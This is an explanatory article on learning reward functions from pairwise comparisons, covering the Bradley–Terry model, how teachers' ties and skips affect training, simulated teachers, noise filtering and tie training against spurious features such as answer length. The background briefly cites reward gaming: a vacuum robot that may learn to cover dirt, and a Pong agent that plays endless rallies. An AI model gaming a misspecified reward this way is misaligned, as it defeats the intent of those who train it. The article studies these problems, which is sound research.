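# Ties, abstentions and rankings: learning from a teacher when behaviours are too similar to compare

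## Background: learning a reward function from comparisons

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. At each time step the agent observes the state of its environment, such as the positions and speeds of a simulated robot's joints. It then picks an action using its policy, the rule that maps states to actions. The environment moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number that rates how good the step was. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward over time.

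For many tasks, the hard part is writing the reward function. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and it isn't clear what formula to use. A formula that looks right can also reward the wrong behaviour. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) describes a robotic vacuum cleaner that is rewarded once all the dirt is gone, but it detects dirt only through a camera, so it may learn to cover the dirt up.

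Preference-based reinforcement learning does not need a hand-written reward function. A teacher, who may be a person, a scripted program or an AI model, looks at two recordings of the agent's behaviour and says which is better. A learning algorithm infers a reward function from many such answers, and the agent trains on that. The teacher compares recordings instead of scoring each one mostly because, as Christiano and colleagues found, humans can give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent absolute scores.

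### The training loop

A trajectory is a recorded run of states and actions, and a segment is a short clip of a trajectory. A query is one question to the teacher about two or more segments, usually two of equal length.

1. The agent acts in its environment under its current policy, and the system records the trajectories.
2. The system picks pairs of segments from the recordings and sends them to the teacher.
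3. A neural network called the reward model takes in a state and an action and outputs a number. Supervised learning adjusts the network until its outputs, summed over each segment, fit the teacher's answers as well as possible.
4. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on the reward model's outputs, as if they came from the environment.

The new policy produces new behaviour, which supplies new segments for the teacher to compare, and the cycle repeats. This saves the teacher work because the reward model scores every step the agent takes, while the teacher sees only a small fraction of them, less than 1% in the 2017 experiments.

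The idea is older than 2017, but earlier systems handled small problems and typically assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of features a programmer had picked by hand. Some asked people to compare whole trajectories. Christiano and colleagues replaced the weighted sum with a deep neural network and the whole trajectories with clips of one to two seconds, and most later work builds on their version. Contractors answered the average query in three to five seconds. The clip length was a compromise, because longer clips gave the reward model more information per clip but less per frame, while with very short clips people spent most of their time working out what they were looking at.

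Agents trained with 700 human answers per task performed nearly as well on eight simulated robotics tasks as agents trained on the true reward. The authors also used 900 queries and less than an hour of human time to teach the Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do a series of backflips, a behaviour that had no reward function. Results on Atari games were weaker, even with 5,500 human answers per game. In Qbert, the agent never learned to beat the first level from human feedback, and the authors suspect that short clips of the game are confusing and hard to judge.

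### From answers to a reward: the Bradley–Terry model

Step 3 needs a rule that connects rewards to answers. Take two segments, A and B, and add up the reward model's outputs along each. The difference between the two sums, A's minus B's, is the learned reward gap. (The true reward gap is the same difference computed with the true reward, the one that the teacher's judgements are supposed to reflect.) The Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, turns the gap into a probability by way of the logistic function:

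P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap))

The Elo rating used in chess is closely related, with the difference between two players' points giving the odds of one beating the other. Preference-based methods still use the formula. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), which uses a vision-language model as the teacher, fits the reward for its pairwise baselines with it. The Plackett–Luce model extends the formula to rankings of several items.

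To train the reward model, the system records each answer as a pair of numbers, (1, 0) if the teacher preferred A and (0, 1) if the teacher preferred B. Call them y_A and y_B. The cross-entropy loss for one query is

loss = −[ y_A · log P(A preferred to B) + y_B · log P(B preferred to A) ]

and training minimises the total over all queries. The loss is small when the model gave a high probability to the answer that the teacher actually gave, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Three learned gaps show how this behaves (natural logarithms):

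| Learned gap (A minus B) | P(A preferred) | Loss if the teacher answers A | Loss if the teacher answers B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 2.13 |

At a gap of 2, an answer of B is unlikely and produces a large loss. At a gap of 0.2, the two answers produce nearly the same loss, because the formula predicts that the teacher will pick B 45 times in 100. The Bradley–Terry model therefore predicts near-random answers on close pairs (pairs whose true gap is too small for the teacher to order reliably).

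In the long run, noisy answers even help. Suppose that a hundred independent answers on one pair came out 55 to 45. The gap that minimises the loss is then log(55/45), or about 0.2, so the split shows how far apart the segments are. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove more generally that, with unlimited data, comparisons with this kind of noise carry more information about the reward than comparisons from a teacher who never errs, which reveal only the order of the segments. But a system with a budget of 700 queries will rarely ask about the same pair twice, and a single answer on a close pair is close to a coin flip. The loss still treats that answer as evidence. Its slope with respect to the gap is P minus y_A, so at a learned gap of zero, an answer of A pushes the gap up with strength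 0.5 and an answer of B pushes it down with the same strength, even if the answer was luck.

Real teachers do not follow the formula exactly. Some versions multiply the gap by a constant, where a very large value describes a teacher who always picks the higher sum and zero describes one who answers at random. Under the plain formula, errors also die out as the gap grows, whereas people make occasional mistakes however obvious the answer. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the human answers at random, which caps the predicted probability at 0.95. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that when no reward function could have produced the answers, minimising the loss still yields the nearest Bradley–Terry model, where "nearest" gives more weight to pairs that appear more often in the data. The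 choice of pairs to show the teacher therefore affects which model is learned, as well as the effort needed to learn it.

### Only differences in reward are identifiable

The formula depends on the reward only through the gap. Adding a constant c to the reward of every step raises the total reward of a 50-step segment by 50c. Both segments in a query have the same length, so they gain the same amount and the gap does not change. Every probability stays the same, so we cannot distinguish the two reward functions from any number of answers.

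This is often harmless. If every episode lasts equally long, the constant raises all totals by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. But if episodes can end early, the constant can change which policy is best. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a grid world in which the agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. If every reward is raised by 2, each step earns a point and the best policy is never to reach the goal. Both reward functions fit comparisons between equal-length segments equally well. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by removing all variable-length episodes from their tasks, and they rescaled the learned rewards to have a mean of zero and a fixed spread.

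For the same reason, the gap between two segments does not show how good either one is. A pair of excellent segments and a pair of dreadful ones can both have a gap of zero, and the Bradley–Terry model then treats the two pairs alike.

Researchers also disagree about whether people compare segments by summed reward. Knox and colleagues think they often don't. In the same grid world, suppose one two-step segment heads for the goal and another wanders the wrong way. Both sum to −2, so the formula predicts that people will choose each equally often, yet most people would pick the first without hesitation. Knox and colleagues propose replacing summed reward with regret, which measures how far a segment falls short of the best possible decisions. Regret predicted the human answers they collected better than summed reward did. The standard methods still use summed reward, so a small reward gap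 is a good sign that a pair is hard to judge only to the extent that the teacher judges by summed reward too.

### Test tasks, a baseline, and two settings

Most experiments in this field use two families of simulated tasks. Meta-World is a set of manipulation tasks for a robot arm, such as pressing a button or sweeping an object into a hole. The DeepMind Control Suite provides locomotion tasks, in which a two-legged Walker, a four-legged Quadruped or a Cheetah learns to move. Researchers usually report the success rate on Meta-World and the total true reward on the Control Suite.

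They can do so because these tasks come with a hand-written reward, which the experimenters hide from the agent and use to score it. The hidden reward also lets them replace people with a simulated teacher, which adds up the true reward of each segment and picks the one with the larger sum, instantly and for free. *SPEAR* (2026) objects that such a teacher is unrealistic and defeats the purpose of a method meant for tasks without a reward. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) had already tried to make simulated teachers more realistic with a benchmark that gives them human-like faults, such as short memory and occasional mistakes.

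The usual baseline is PEBBLE (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), which keeps the 2017 loop but makes two main changes. First, before the first query, the agent explores without a task, earning an artificial reward for reaching states unlike those it has already visited. Without this stage, the agent's early movements are so aimless that two clips give a teacher little to compare. Second, PEBBLE keeps all past experience and recomputes its rewards whenever the reward model changes, so it learns more from each answer. Christiano's group had used reinforcement learning algorithms that discard data after each update, because a changing reward model makes the old reward values wrong. On three locomotion tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 queries to a simulated teacher matched an agent trained directly on the true reward. A reimplementation of the 2017 method fell short of its own true-reward counterpart, even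 with at least as many queries.

Everything so far describes the online setting, where the agent keeps acting and the teacher keeps answering. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) defines the offline setting as one where the learner gets a fixed collection of trajectories without rewards, along with answers on some pairs of segments, and cannot interact with the environment further. *PrefMoE* (2026), for instance, trains on labels that crowdworkers had supplied for earlier studies. Offline work is cheaper and easier to repeat, but the learner can't make up for a bad set of queries by asking better ones. Christiano and colleagues saw a version of this problem when they collected all their answers at the start of training. On the game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played endless identical rallies.

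The methods in both settings assume that the teacher can choose between the segments. In *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues tested learning algorithms with a simulated teacher that drew its answers at random from the Bradley–Terry formula, so its errors fell mostly on close pairs. Performance often suffered even though the algorithms assumed exactly that formula, which suggests how much it matters that the teacher can choose. A person facing a close pair can also decline to answer, and the contractors of 2017 already had buttons for "tie" and "can't tell". What should the learner do when the teacher cannot say which segment is better?

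## Why a teacher cannot order some pairs, and how often this happens

The right response to "I can't say" depends on why the teacher could not answer, which can happen in at least five situations. In the examples below, the teacher compares short clips of a two-legged robot that should walk forward.

| Situation | The two clips | True reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| The clips look alike | Both robots walk steadily, one of them 2% faster | Small, but rarely zero |
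| The clips look different but are equally good | One robot takes long, slow strides and the other short, quick ones, at the same speed | About zero |
| Both clips are worthless | One robot lies on its face, the other on its back | About zero |
| Each clip wins on a different criterion | One robot walks fast but hunched, the other upright but slowly | Depends on how much speed and posture count |
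| The clip hides what matters | One robot drags its far leg, but the near leg blocks the camera's view of it | Possibly large |

When the clips look alike or hide something, one robot is better but the teacher can't see it. Slow motion or a second camera might help. In the other three situations, the teacher can see everything and still has no preference, so "I can't say" is a true statement about the clips' value, and better video would not change it. This distinction is slightly less clear for worthless clips, because a patient teacher might notice that one of the fallen robots is closer to getting up.

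Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025) point out in *DAPPER* that when two behaviours are equally good or similarly bad, a person may easily tell the trajectories apart but be unable to tell which is preferable. In one of their tasks, a four-legged robot should hold its body 45 cm above the ground. Crouching at 37 cm looks quite different from standing at 53 cm, but both miss the target by 8 cm, so a teacher who cares only about closeness to the target has no reason to prefer either.

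It matters which of these the teacher means, because two clips that each look the same as a third may not look the same as each other. Suppose that faster is better and the teacher notices only speed differences of 0.05 metres per second or more. Three clips show the robot walking at 1.00, 1.04 and 1.08 metres per second. The teacher can't order the first and second clips, or the second and third, but can see that the third beats the first. If the learner had recorded the two unordered pairs as equally good, this last answer would contradict them, which can't happen when the clips really are equally good.

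A "can't decide" button only catches difficulties that the teacher notices, and when details are hidden, the teacher may not know that anything is missing. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot arm that should move a barely visible football into a goal. A teacher who overlooks the ball will probably give a confident wrong answer instead of skipping the query. In the paper, an AI teacher made this mistake when the ball was already in the goal. It took the ball to be out of view and preferred the other image.

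Most systems don't ask the teacher why it can't order a pair. People in Kadokawa's experiment had a single button for all kinds of indecision, and the system gives the same label to behaviours that are equally good and behaviours that are hard to rank. Li and colleagues told their AI teacher to reply −1 if it was unsure or if there was no difference. Even simulated teachers with the same name can model different situations. The "skip" teacher in the *B-Pref* benchmark skips pairs in which the segments earn too little reward, which corresponds to worthless clips. The one in *CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) skips pairs whose reward gap is too small, however good the segments are.

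### What people can tell apart

Three experiments measured how well people order pairs of different difficulty. All three were by-products of work on new learning methods designed to choose pairs that are easier to judge.

In *S-EPOA*, Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024) did the labelling themselves, using a forced choice. They watched pairs of 1.5-second clips (50 time steps) from four locomotion tasks, picked the better clip in each pair, and then checked their choices against the true reward. They labelled 60 pairs at each of three return differences (500, 100 and 10), where the return is the total true reward. Their choices matched the true reward less often as the difference shrank.

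The written instructions removed most conflicts between criteria. For the running Walker, labellers first looked for the robot that stood upright, and they compared speeds only if both robots were upright or neither was. Similar-looking clips are therefore the most likely source of error, but the way errors were scored may also have contributed. A step on the Control Suite earns at most 1 point, so a 50-step clip can't earn more than 50. The differences of 500 and 100 presumably refer to the full runs from which the clips came. If so, some recorded errors may have been fair judgements of the clips, since a poor run can contain a good second and a half.

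*CLARIFY*, which shares four authors with *S-EPOA*, also used its authors as labellers but let them skip unclear queries. It measured the share of queries they answered and the accuracy of those answers. The tasks were turning a dial and hammering a nail, with return differences of 300, 100 and 10, and the walking Walker, with differences of 30, 10 and 1 because its rewards are on a smaller scale. The labellers judged 20 queries for each difference, across three random seeds. As the return difference shrank, they answered fewer queries and were less accurate on the ones they did answer, so skipping did not solve the whole problem.

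Mu and colleagues also had people label queries for the walking Walker during training, with 100 queries in each of three runs per method. Disagreement sampling selects the pairs on which an ensemble of reward models differs most. With this method, the labellers answered 53% of the queries and 67% of their answers agreed with the true reward, so only about 36 queries in 100 produced a correct answer. With CLARIFY, which was built to avoid unclear pairs, the labellers still answered only 63% of the queries, and 87% of their answers were correct.

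Kadokawa and colleagues controlled the difficulty more carefully. Five participants each answered the same 105 queries in a random order. Each query showed a reference video of the four-legged robot in the target posture above two candidate videos. The participant chose "left is better", "right is better" or "can't decide", which took about seven seconds on average. The candidates combined five body heights with five angles of tilt. The researchers asked participants to consider both height and tilt but let them decide which mattered more.

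The authors scored each candidate by dividing its error on each feature by the width of that feature's range, adding the two results and dividing the sum by √2. A query's difficulty depended on the gap between its two candidates' scores. Heights came in steps of 8 cm on a 40 cm range, so one step changes the score by 0.2/√2, or about 0.14, and so does one 4-degree step of tilt. The largest possible gap is about 0.57, between a perfect posture and one at the extreme on both features.

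Participants chose "can't decide" on about 60% of the closest queries. They used the option less as the difference grew, and nobody used it above 0.4. When they did choose a side, they were right more than 80% of the time at every level of difficulty, and always right above 0.3. Someone who guessed on close pairs would be right about half the time, so these participants seem to have had a fair sense of which pairs they could order.

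A difference of more than 0.4 takes three steps, for example a perfect posture against one that is 16 cm too tall and tilted by 4 degrees. Participants therefore stopped hesitating altogether only when the candidates were far apart. The 60% figure also combines pairs that look alike with pairs that look different but are equally good, because a crouching robot and an equally over-tall one have a difference of zero. Some of the wrong answers may also have been disagreements with the score, which counts height and tilt equally. A participant who cared mostly about tilt could be marked wrong for a sensible choice.

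The three experiments had at most twelve labellers in total. *S-EPOA* has five authors and *CLARIFY* has six, at most seven different people between them, and Kadokawa had five participants. If labellers get 16 of 20 queries right, their true accuracy could be from about 60% to 90%. The authors who labelled their own queries also knew the tasks well, and the instructions in *CLARIFY* named components of the hidden reward, such as standing and moving, so ordinary labellers would probably do worse. In all three experiments, people struggled more as the gap shrank, but the exact percentages may not carry over to other tasks or people.

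All three papers then use simulated teachers with a sharp threshold. The teacher in *S-EPOA* answers at random when the returns of two runs differ by less than 10%, 20% or 30% of the recent average. The teacher in *DAPPER* cannot order two behaviours when their scores differ by less than 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4, depending on the experiment. The human participants' cutoff was less sharp, as they still answered about 40% of the closest queries.

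AI teachers also have trouble with close pairs, and they are less likely to abstain. Kadokawa and colleagues replaced the human with GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI. They were concerned that such models rarely choose "can't decide", so they wrote a statistical test into the prompt and told the model to choose a side only if the measured postures differed significantly. The model then gave no preference on 47% of queries that compared clips from a single policy, which is the usual way to make queries. Only 62% of the preferences it did give were correct.

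### Why errors on close pairs differ from random errors

Researchers often simulate a fallible teacher by flipping a fixed share of its answers at random. If 10% are flipped, every answer is 90% reliable, whether the pair is easy or hard. A teacher that guesses on the closest fifth of the pairs and is always right on the rest also gets 10% wrong, but all its errors fall on the closest pairs, where its answers contain no information.

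An error on a close pair should do less damage, because ranking two segments of nearly equal value in the wrong order barely distorts the reward. But the error is also harder to find, because a wrong answer has a much larger loss than a right one only when the learned gap between the segments is large.

Methods that clean up noisy answers rely on this contrast. RIME, a method from 2024, keeps answers that fit the reward model's predictions and reverses those that strongly contradict them. Mu and colleagues, who compared S-EPOA with RIME, set RIME's upper limit at 3 ln 10 (about 6.9), so it reverses an answer only if the reward model gave that answer a probability below one in a thousand. If the reward model is roughly right about a close pair, neither answer comes near that limit.

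Li and colleagues tested RIME on what they call feature-dependent noise, meaning errors whose probability depends on what the clips show. There were no human teachers in these tests. A scripted teacher answered from the true reward, and the authors then corrupted 10% to 40% of its answers. In one version, errors became more likely as the two trajectories became more similar. In another, the authors reversed the answers on the pairs with the smallest learned gaps. These are the average final returns of agents trained with RIME, where higher is better:

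| Task | Wrong answers | Random flips | Errors on similar trajectories | Errors on small learned gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 10% | 848 | 777 | 918 |
| Walker | 30% | 363 | 517 | 498 |
| Cheetah | 10% | 652 | 585 | 550 |
| Cheetah | 30% | 473 | 381 | 182 |
| Quadruped | 10% | 575 | 443 | 460 |
| Quadruped | 30% | 313 | 214 | 195 |

Across the eight kinds of structured error tested on these tasks, when 10% of the answers were wrong, RIME did worse with structured errors than with random flips in 83% of comparisons. The figure was 46% at an error rate of 20%, 75% at 30% and 67% at 40%. Each average comes from only five runs, which varied a lot. For Quadruped with 10% random flips, the standard deviation was 270, about twice the difference between that result and the one for similar trajectories.

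Li and colleagues suggest that errors on similar trajectories are easier to cope with, because similar trajectories earn similar rewards. Their results support this mainly for Walker. In Cheetah and Quadruped, such errors usually hurt more than random flips did, possibly because they were hard to find, even though each one does less damage.

The version based on learned gaps produces more damaging errors than a confused person would. It reverses every answer in the group it targets, whereas someone who can't see a difference still guesses right about half the time. Consistently reversed answers train the reward model towards the wrong ordering, while random guesses roughly cancel out. The learned gap is also a poor guide to what people find hard, especially early in training, when the reward model may give similar scores to two segments that any person could order.

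Tests with AI teachers, whose mistakes were not scripted, gave a more encouraging result on one easy task. Li and colleagues asked Qwen 2.5 VL, a family of vision-language models, to compare images from CartPole, in which a cart must keep a pole upright. The smallest model was wrong 46% of the time, mostly on images with similar pole angles. The agent it taught reached a return of −201, against −2,237 for an agent trained on answers with the same share flipped at random. Presumably the model was right often enough about the obvious cases, and CartPole may not require much more than that. The advantage disappeared with two larger models, which were wrong on 7% and 0.8% of queries, though Li and colleagues ran each of those only once. On the harder football task, the models were wrong on 30% to 46% of queries, and no agent solved the task with either the models' own errors or random flips.

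It is also unclear whether a noise filter is worth using when errors are structured. Li and colleagues report that methods without one can beat RIME in most settings. Their final returns support this for Cheetah, where PEBBLE or another method without a filter usually did better. The Walker results were mixed, and in Quadruped RIME had the best return in nearly every setting with 10% or 20% wrong answers.

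A simpler remedy worked better in a small test on Walker. The authors assumed they knew that the teacher tended to err on similar trajectories, and trained only on the pairs least likely to be wrong. When they also knew the overall error rate, and so how many pairs to leave out, this consistently beat RIME alone. At error rates of 30% and 40%, even discarding half the answers helped. Information about where a teacher goes wrong is not normally available, but a teacher who can decline to answer supplies some of it.

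## Dropping the query or recording an even split

Most systems still handle an undecided teacher the way Christiano's group did in 2017. When a contractor pressed "can't tell", the group dropped the query from the training data. When the contractor pressed "tie", the group kept the query and labelled it (0.5, 0.5), an even split. Lee and colleagues built the same two rules into the *B-Pref* benchmark. Neither rule changes the Bradley–Terry formula or the cross-entropy loss, so both are easy to add to existing code. However, they affect the reward model very differently.

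### What an even split does to the reward

Write d for the learned gap between segments A and B, and σ for the logistic function, so that the predicted probability of an answer for A is σ(d). Setting both y_A and y_B to 0.5 in the cross-entropy loss gives

loss on a tie = −½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d)

The slope of the loss with respect to the gap is still P minus y_A, which is now

slope = σ(d) − 0.5

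If d is positive, so is the slope, and training lowers A's total reward and raises B's. If d is negative, the opposite happens. This adjustment stops only when the two totals are equal.

| Learned gap d | Loss on a tie | Slope on a tie | Slope if the teacher answers A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0 | −0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.698 | 0.05 | −0.45 |
| 2 | 1.127 | 0.38 | −0.12 |
| 5 | 2.507 | 0.49 | −0.01 |

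A tie therefore pulls the two rewards together, more strongly the further apart they are. A dropped query has a slope of zero at every gap, so it doesn't change the reward model, even if the model puts a gap of 5 between two segments that the teacher found equal. The table also shows that the loss on a tie never falls below 0.693 (the logarithm of 2), so a rise in the average training loss may only mean that the teacher has started giving more ties.

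The slope of the loss for an ordinary answer never reaches zero, so on its own the answer keeps pushing the two rewards apart, though ever more weakly. A tie limits the gap because its loss is the average of the losses for the two ordinary answers, so it counts as half an answer for A and half for B. If a pair receives one answer for A and one tie, the score is 1.5 to 0.5, and the best-fitting gap is log 3, or about 1.1.

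Recording a tie can be useful even when the two behaviours are not exactly equal. In the earlier example of robots walking at 1.00, 1.04 and 1.08 metres per second, the teacher can order only the slowest and the fastest. If the system records even splits for the two close pairs and an ordinary answer for the third, the total loss is smallest when neighbouring robots' scores differ by about 0.76. The middle robot's score is then halfway between the other two, and the fastest has a predicted 82% chance of being preferred to the slowest. If the system drops the two close pairs instead, it has no information about the middle robot.

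An even split does more harm when the clip doesn't show something important, such as a dragging leg, because it pulls the learned reward gap towards zero even if the true gap is large. Dropping the query avoids this, and the reward model can still learn the difference from other clips.

A label can also fall between an even split and an ordinary answer. Lee and colleagues tried recording every answer as (0.95, 0.05) to protect the reward model from a simulated teacher that gets 10% of its answers wrong. With this label, training stops widening the gap between the two behaviours' predicted rewards at log 19, or about 2.9. They found only marginal gains on Walker.

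### Simulated teachers that skip, tie or guess

Much of the evidence on ties and skips comes from simulated teachers, so the exact rules that these teachers follow matter.

In *B-Pref*, the Skip and Equal teachers both use a threshold of 10% of the reward that an average segment earns under the current policy. If the agent averages 600 points over a 1,000-step run, a 50-step segment earns 30 on average and the threshold is 3. The Skip teacher drops a query if the better segment earns less than 3. The Equal teacher records an even split if the two segments differ by less than 3. Otherwise, both teachers always pick the segment with the higher total reward.

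In *CLARIFY*, Mu and colleagues tested a teacher that skips close pairs, using what they call skip rates of 0.5 and 0.7. They leave the skipped pairs out of reward learning but use them to train a separate network that helps choose later queries.

In *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Metcalf, Sarabia and Theobald (2022) describe a skip teacher that discards a random 10% of queries. Their Equal teacher records a tie when the returns of two segments differ by less than 0.5% of the recent average return for a whole run. With 50-step segments and 1,000-step runs, this matches the *B-Pref* threshold, because each segment is a twentieth of a run and a twentieth of 10% is 0.5%. They ran the *B-Pref* code and refer readers to that benchmark for details, so their skip teacher may have been the *B-Pref* one, loosely described.

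The table shows how these teachers, and the guessing teacher from *S-EPOA*, would respond to three pairs of segments. The threshold is 3 points for every teacher that uses one.

| Teacher | 2 points against 1 | 40 points against 39 | 40 points against 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect teacher | Picks the better | Picks the better | Picks the better |
| Skip, Lee and colleagues | Drops the query | Picks the better | Picks the better |
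| Equal, Lee and colleagues | Tie | Tie | Picks the better |
| Skip, Mu and colleagues | Drops the query | Drops the query | Picks the better |
| Skip, Metcalf and colleagues | Drops 1 in 10 | Drops 1 in 10 | Drops 1 in 10 |
| *S-EPOA* | Guesses | Guesses | Picks the better |

These differences affect how to read one of the best-known results on the subject. Lee and colleagues found that on Quadruped, one of their harder tasks, agents did better with the Equal or Skip teacher than with a perfect teacher that orders every pair correctly. When they discuss the result, they describe Skip as "skipping the queries with similar behaviors", but their published algorithm checks only whether the better segment falls below the threshold, not whether the two are similar.

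The description is partly right. Rewards on the Control Suite are never negative, so two segments that each earn less than 3 points also differ by less than 3. The Equal teacher would therefore call a tie on every pair that the Skip teacher drops. But the Skip teacher still always ranks a 40-point segment above a 39-point one. If the code matches the published algorithm, the good result with Skip suggests that the reward model can be trained well without answers about pairs of failed segments. It is not evidence for dropping close pairs of good segments.

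The Equal result is more relevant to close pairs, and it favours keeping them as ties. This may be because a perfect teacher's answers don't show how far apart two behaviours are. The teacher gives the same answer for 40 points against 39 as for 40 against 10, and training widens both gaps. An even split shows that 40 and 39 are close. Lee and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they claim the advantage only for hard tasks like Quadruped.

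In *B-Pref*, skipped queries appear to count against the budget, although Lee and colleagues don't say so directly. The system asks about a fixed number of pairs in each feedback session, and the algorithm has no step that replaces a skipped pair. If skipped queries do count, the Skip teacher beat the perfect teacher on Quadruped while supplying fewer labels. Metcalf and colleagues discard 10% of the queries already drawn, so a budget of 500 would leave about 450 labels.

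Counting skipped queries toward the budget makes sense when the teacher is a person, who has to watch both clips before skipping. At the 53% answer rate that *CLARIFY*'s labellers reached with disagreement sampling, 100 labels would take about 189 queries, and a budget counted in labels would leave out the 89 or so skips. A tie also uses up a query, but the system gets a label for it. In *B-Pref*, the query selection methods that drew the most ties from the Equal teacher also produced the best agents.

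### Tests of ties as training data

In *Multi-Type Preference Learning*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to learn more from ties by splitting the training loss in two. They kept the cross-entropy loss for ordinary answers and used the square of the learned gap for tied pairs, usually with a weight of 0.05. They added this to PEBBLE and three other methods and tested all four on ten Control Suite tasks, using the Equal teacher and 200 to 1,000 queries.

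The average true reward rose in all 40 combinations of method and task. The mean gain was 27% across eight of the tasks. Liu and colleagues excluded the other two from that figure because their gains were very large. In one of those two, the agent must guide a ball to the centre of an area, and the teacher picked a winner in less than 5% of its answers. PEBBLE scored about 1 point on this task without the new loss and 677 with it.

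The individual gains are less certain than the overall pattern. Each average comes from only five runs. PEBBLE's average rose from 563 to 706 on one task, but the standard deviations were above 330 in both conditions. The tie weights also differed between tasks and methods, which may have favoured the proposed version.

A bigger problem is that the paper does not specify how the unmodified methods handled ties. If they dropped ties, the experiment shows that using ties is better than ignoring them. If they recorded ties as even splits, it shows only that the new loss works better than the standard one, possibly because of its weighting. When 95% of the labels are ties, ordinary answers make up only a twentieth of a loss averaged over all labels. Liu and colleagues averaged the two groups separately and gave ordinary answers the larger weight, which kept the ties from dominating the loss.

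Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy directly compared dropping ties with splitting them in *RENEW* (July 2026) and found little difference. They use preferences to train a world model, a network that predicts what the environment will do next. A scripted labeller prefers whichever of two predicted steps is closer to the truth, and records a tie if both are equally wrong. They trained on 10,000 labels in each of three grid puzzles, with two ways of choosing queries, and either left the ties out or included them as 0.5.

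The results were mixed. In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, including ties lowered the prediction error from 0.115 to 0.086 when the system chose queries uniformly, but raised it from 0.078 to 0.085 when the system concentrated on uncertain predictions. Most of the differences were within the confidence intervals, and dropping ties remained the default.

The ties may have made so little difference partly because the world model generates both predictions itself, and in a simple grid these may often be identical. The learned gap between identical predictions is already zero, so by the slope formula an even split has no effect. Ties between two different pieces of behaviour could matter more, so this result doesn't settle the question for reward models.

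### Tie training

In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) use ties to stop language models from valuing the wrong things when they learn from people's choices between two written answers. Preferred answers are often longer or more agreeable than rejected ones, so a model may learn to favour length and agreement for their own sake. The paper calls such features spurious, meaning that they go along with preferred answers in the training data but don't make an answer better.

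The training method they analyse, direct preference optimisation, has no separate reward model. It calculates an implicit reward from how much more likely the language model is than a fixed reference model to give an answer. It applies the same logistic loss to the difference between two answers' implicit rewards, so the same mathematics applies to ties.

Tie training adds pairs of answers that are equally good but differ in their spurious features. For each pair, a coin flip decides which answer to record as the winner, so the expected loss is the same as with an even split.

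A small example shows how this works. Suppose that answers have only two features, quality and length, and only quality matters. The gap between two answers is

gap = w_q × (difference in quality) + w_l × (difference in length)

and training has to find the weights w_q and w_l. For each pair in the training data, subtract the rejected answer's features from the preferred answer's. Suppose that the difference averages 0.2 for quality and 0.15 for length, that the average squared difference is 1 for each feature, and that the average product of the two differences is 0.5, because better answers tend to be longer. If the gaps are small, a straight line is a good approximation to the logistic curve, and the best weights satisfy

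w_q + 0.5 w_l = 0.4

0.5 w_q + w_l = 0.3

The solution is w_q = 0.333 and w_l = 0.133, so the model gives length some weight even though length has no value. If one answer is better than another by 1 unit but shorter by 3, the difference in their scores is 0.333 − 0.4 = −0.07, and the model scores the worse answer higher.

Next, make half of the training data ties with equal quality and an average squared difference in length of 1. Because of the coin flips, the ties add nothing to the average differences. They contribute only to the squared length term, and the equations become

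0.5 w_q + 0.25 w_l = 0.2

0.25 w_q + w_l = 0.15

Now w_q = 0.371 and w_l = 0.057. The weight on length has fallen by more than half, and the gap between the same two answers is +0.2, so the model ranks the better one higher.

The paper proves general versions of both steps for linear models of this kind with small gaps. Under the first theorem, a spurious feature generically receives some weight if preferred answers have more of it on average, or if it correlates with quality. More data from the same source does not remove this weight. "Generically" allows for exceptions, one of which is important. In the example, the weight on length would be exactly zero if preferred answers were longer by 0.10 on average, the amount their higher quality alone predicts (0.5 × 0.2). The actual difference is 0.05 larger, which produces the weight on length. If the teacher's answers followed the Bradley–Terry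 model on quality alone, there would be no such excess, and the correlation between length and quality would do no harm.

The second theorem says that adding ties shrinks the weight on spurious features, given a further regularity condition. In the simplest case, let a be the share of ordinary pairs in the data, and let λ and s be the average squared spurious difference in ordinary pairs and in ties. The fraction of the spurious weight that remains is at most

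aλ / (aλ + (1 − a)s)

In the example, this limit is one half, and the actual fraction was 43%. If s is five times λ and a quarter of the data are ties, the ties remove at least 62% of the weight. Ties therefore work best when the two answers are equally good but look very different.

Moya and colleagues tested the idea in three settings. In linear models, the weights fell as the formula predicted. They then trained a neural network on artificial data and tested it on pairs in which the spurious correlation was reversed. The network chose the better option about 25% of the time after ordinary training and about 70% when a quarter of the training data were ties. With small training sets, the ties made little visible difference.

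For the third test, they trained a language model to choose between hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, while spurious details such as lobby size and number of employees went along with quality during training. These are the percentages of correct choices:

| Training | Same correlation as in training | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
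| Ordinary pairs only | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| With ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

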